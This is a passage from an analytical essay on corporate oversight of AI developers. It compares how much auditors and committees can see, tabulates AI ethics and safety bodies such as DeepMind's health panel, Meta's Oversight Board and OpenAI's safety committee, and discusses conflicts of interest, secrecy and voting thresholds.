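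Independent directors also need time. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) studied large American industrial companies. It found that boards with an independent majority were no more likely than insider-dominated boards to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance if most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. This is discouraging for AI safety committees, whose members tend to be prominent people with several other jobs.

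### From slides to the right to order a test

| Access | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A briefing with slides | What managers think is important | Whatever they leave out | OpenAI's well-being council on adult mode |
| Internal documents | Holes in the company's own argument | Practices that differ from the paperwork | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report |
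| Staff interviews | Doubts and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention | METR's study of Anthropic's research speed |
| Use of the models | Abilities and flaws that the company missed | Models and uses outside the agreed scope | Transluce at OpenAI |
| The right to order tests and see records | Answers to the overseer's own questions | Problems nobody thinks of, and skilful deception | DeepMind's health panel, in part |

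Each kind of access makes the others more useful. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore sets out three levels that each combine access to a model with information about it. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal background information. At the highest, they can inspect its inner workings and get comprehensive information.

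Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far outsiders can rely on them. At the lowest level, auditors test one system for a few weeks and mostly take the company's word for the rest. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors read internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests, so they can catch careless work and results selected to flatter the company. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic looks closest to this second level.

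At the third level, auditors stay for years, can examine anything and take no money from the company. The fourth level adds surprise inspections and tamper-evident records, and is the only one designed to catch a company determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought neither level was feasible yet, though they guessed that each might cost a few million dollars a year, which is very little for a leading developer.

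Access to information matters even more for a body with a veto, because its members can't tell from a briefing whether there is no problem or a well-hidden one. Suppose a committee reviews 20 launches a year, and four have a serious flaw. Managers mention the flaw in one case, and the committee stops that launch. The other 19 briefings all look fine, so the committee can either approve all 19 launches, including three dangerous ones, or delay all 19, including 16 safe ones. It will presumably approve them, because a committee that delayed every launch would soon lose its veto.

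If the committee could also order its own tests of any five of those 19 launches, picked at random, and the tests always found any flaw, it would have a 62% chance of catching at least one of the three dangerous launches. A manager who hid a flaw would have about a one in four chance of being found out, slightly higher than the chance of a repeat reading in Gujarat. Some managers would find it easier to disclose the flaw.

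*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines regulations that forced some ordinary companies to add outside directors, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened where information was hard to get. The study measured business performance rather than safety, but an AI developer is surely one of the harder kinds of company for an outsider to understand.

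Schuett and colleagues advise getting information from several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't get a better result by withholding information.

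### The record in one table

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays | What it can see | Binding power | Can it publish? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2015 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly, over AGI | Published nothing | Unclear |
| DeepMind's health panel, 2016–2019 | DeepMind | DeepMind | Contracts, staff and the app | None | Yes, freely | Google |
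| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon, with members' approval | Axon | Products in development | None | Yes, once a product was public | Axon |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Unknown | Draft policies, had it met | None | Google planned a report | Google |
| SenseTime's committee, from 2020 | Directors or inside members nominate outsiders | SenseTime | Product reviews | Over releases, on paper | No refusals published | SenseTime |
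| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Its own members and trustees | Meta, through a trust | Case files and Meta's answers | Over posts and accounts | Yes | Meta, by not renewing the money |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, from 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | Test reports, and more on request | None | No | OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic's trust, from 2023 | The trustees | Unclear | Advance notice of major actions | Elects most directors | No known reports | Shareholders, with a large enough majority |
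| OpenAI's safety committee, from 2024 | The Foundation's board | Unclear | Briefings, and more on request | Over releases and safeguards | Keeps proceedings confidential | OpenAI, answering to two states |
| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Briefings | None | No commitment | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, from 2026 | Anthropic chose METR | Donors | Staff, records and internal tools | None | Yes, with redactions | Anthropic |

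It is unclear whether DeepMind's ethics board still exists. Of the other ten bodies, three have ended, none of which had binding power. All four bodies with some binding power have survived. Ten cases are too few to show that binding power helps a body survive. If it made no difference, the three that ended would still all come from the six without binding power in 20 of the 120 possible combinations, or one time in six. Including Salesforce's council, which has no known binding power and has lasted since 2018, raises the chance to about one in five.

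The surviving bodies are also younger. Only two of the seven are more than about three years old, and Axon's board was still operating at that age. A company may also give real power only to a body it already intends to keep, in which case the power would reflect the company's commitment rather than cause the body's survival.

Four of the ten bodies have clearly changed what a company did with a product or a post: DeepMind's health panel, Axon's board, Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's safety committee. Two of the four had binding power. All four dealt with particular products or posts and could question the company about them, which fits the argument about access. Anthropic's trust has much more power than Axon's board had, but it has had no known effect on a product, perhaps because it deals with directors rather than models.

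Any count of known successes will favour bodies that publish their advice. Three of these four bodies did so, and the OpenAI committee's delays became public only in court. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions they changed after a challenge. If ten companies did that for two years, outsiders would learn more than they can from this table.

### Conflicted experts, secrets and split votes

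Many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other experts help if they disclose theirs. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job under an independent lead. An oversight committee could copy this by giving votes only to people without ties to the company and calling conflicted experts as witnesses. But voting members who can't follow the evidence may do what the most confident witness recommends, so at least one of them needs to be an expert.

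Watching a company closely can also make directors worse at advising it. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards overpaid executives less, and their companies manipulated earnings less but made worse acquisitions and had lower market values. A company that wants both friendly advice and strict oversight may do better with two separate bodies.

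Kalkar and colleagues propose varying how much of an evaluator's report each reader sees. The company and the body that supervises evaluators would get everything. Whoever settles a dispute would see the parts that concern it, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company may keep the contents of a decision record secret for a stated reason and period, but must always disclose that the record exists. They would also leave the names of staff who objected out of the public version, so that junior engineers can object without being publicly identified.

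These are good rules for information that really is dangerous or commercially valuable. They work less well when the main evidence is secret, as in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, because readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is still an improvement if the evaluator is independent.

A wide range of views makes a board more likely to spot unfamiliar risks, but it also makes agreement harder. Schuett and colleagues mention 67% as a possible voting threshold, and point out that a high threshold can bias a board towards doing nothing. Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 (66.7%) against the police drone trial, so a 67% threshold would have prevented it from reaching a decision.

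A company could require different numbers of votes for different steps. One worried member might be able to order another test, since a test takes few resources, while delaying a launch would require a majority. Members who lose a vote should also be able to publish their reasons.
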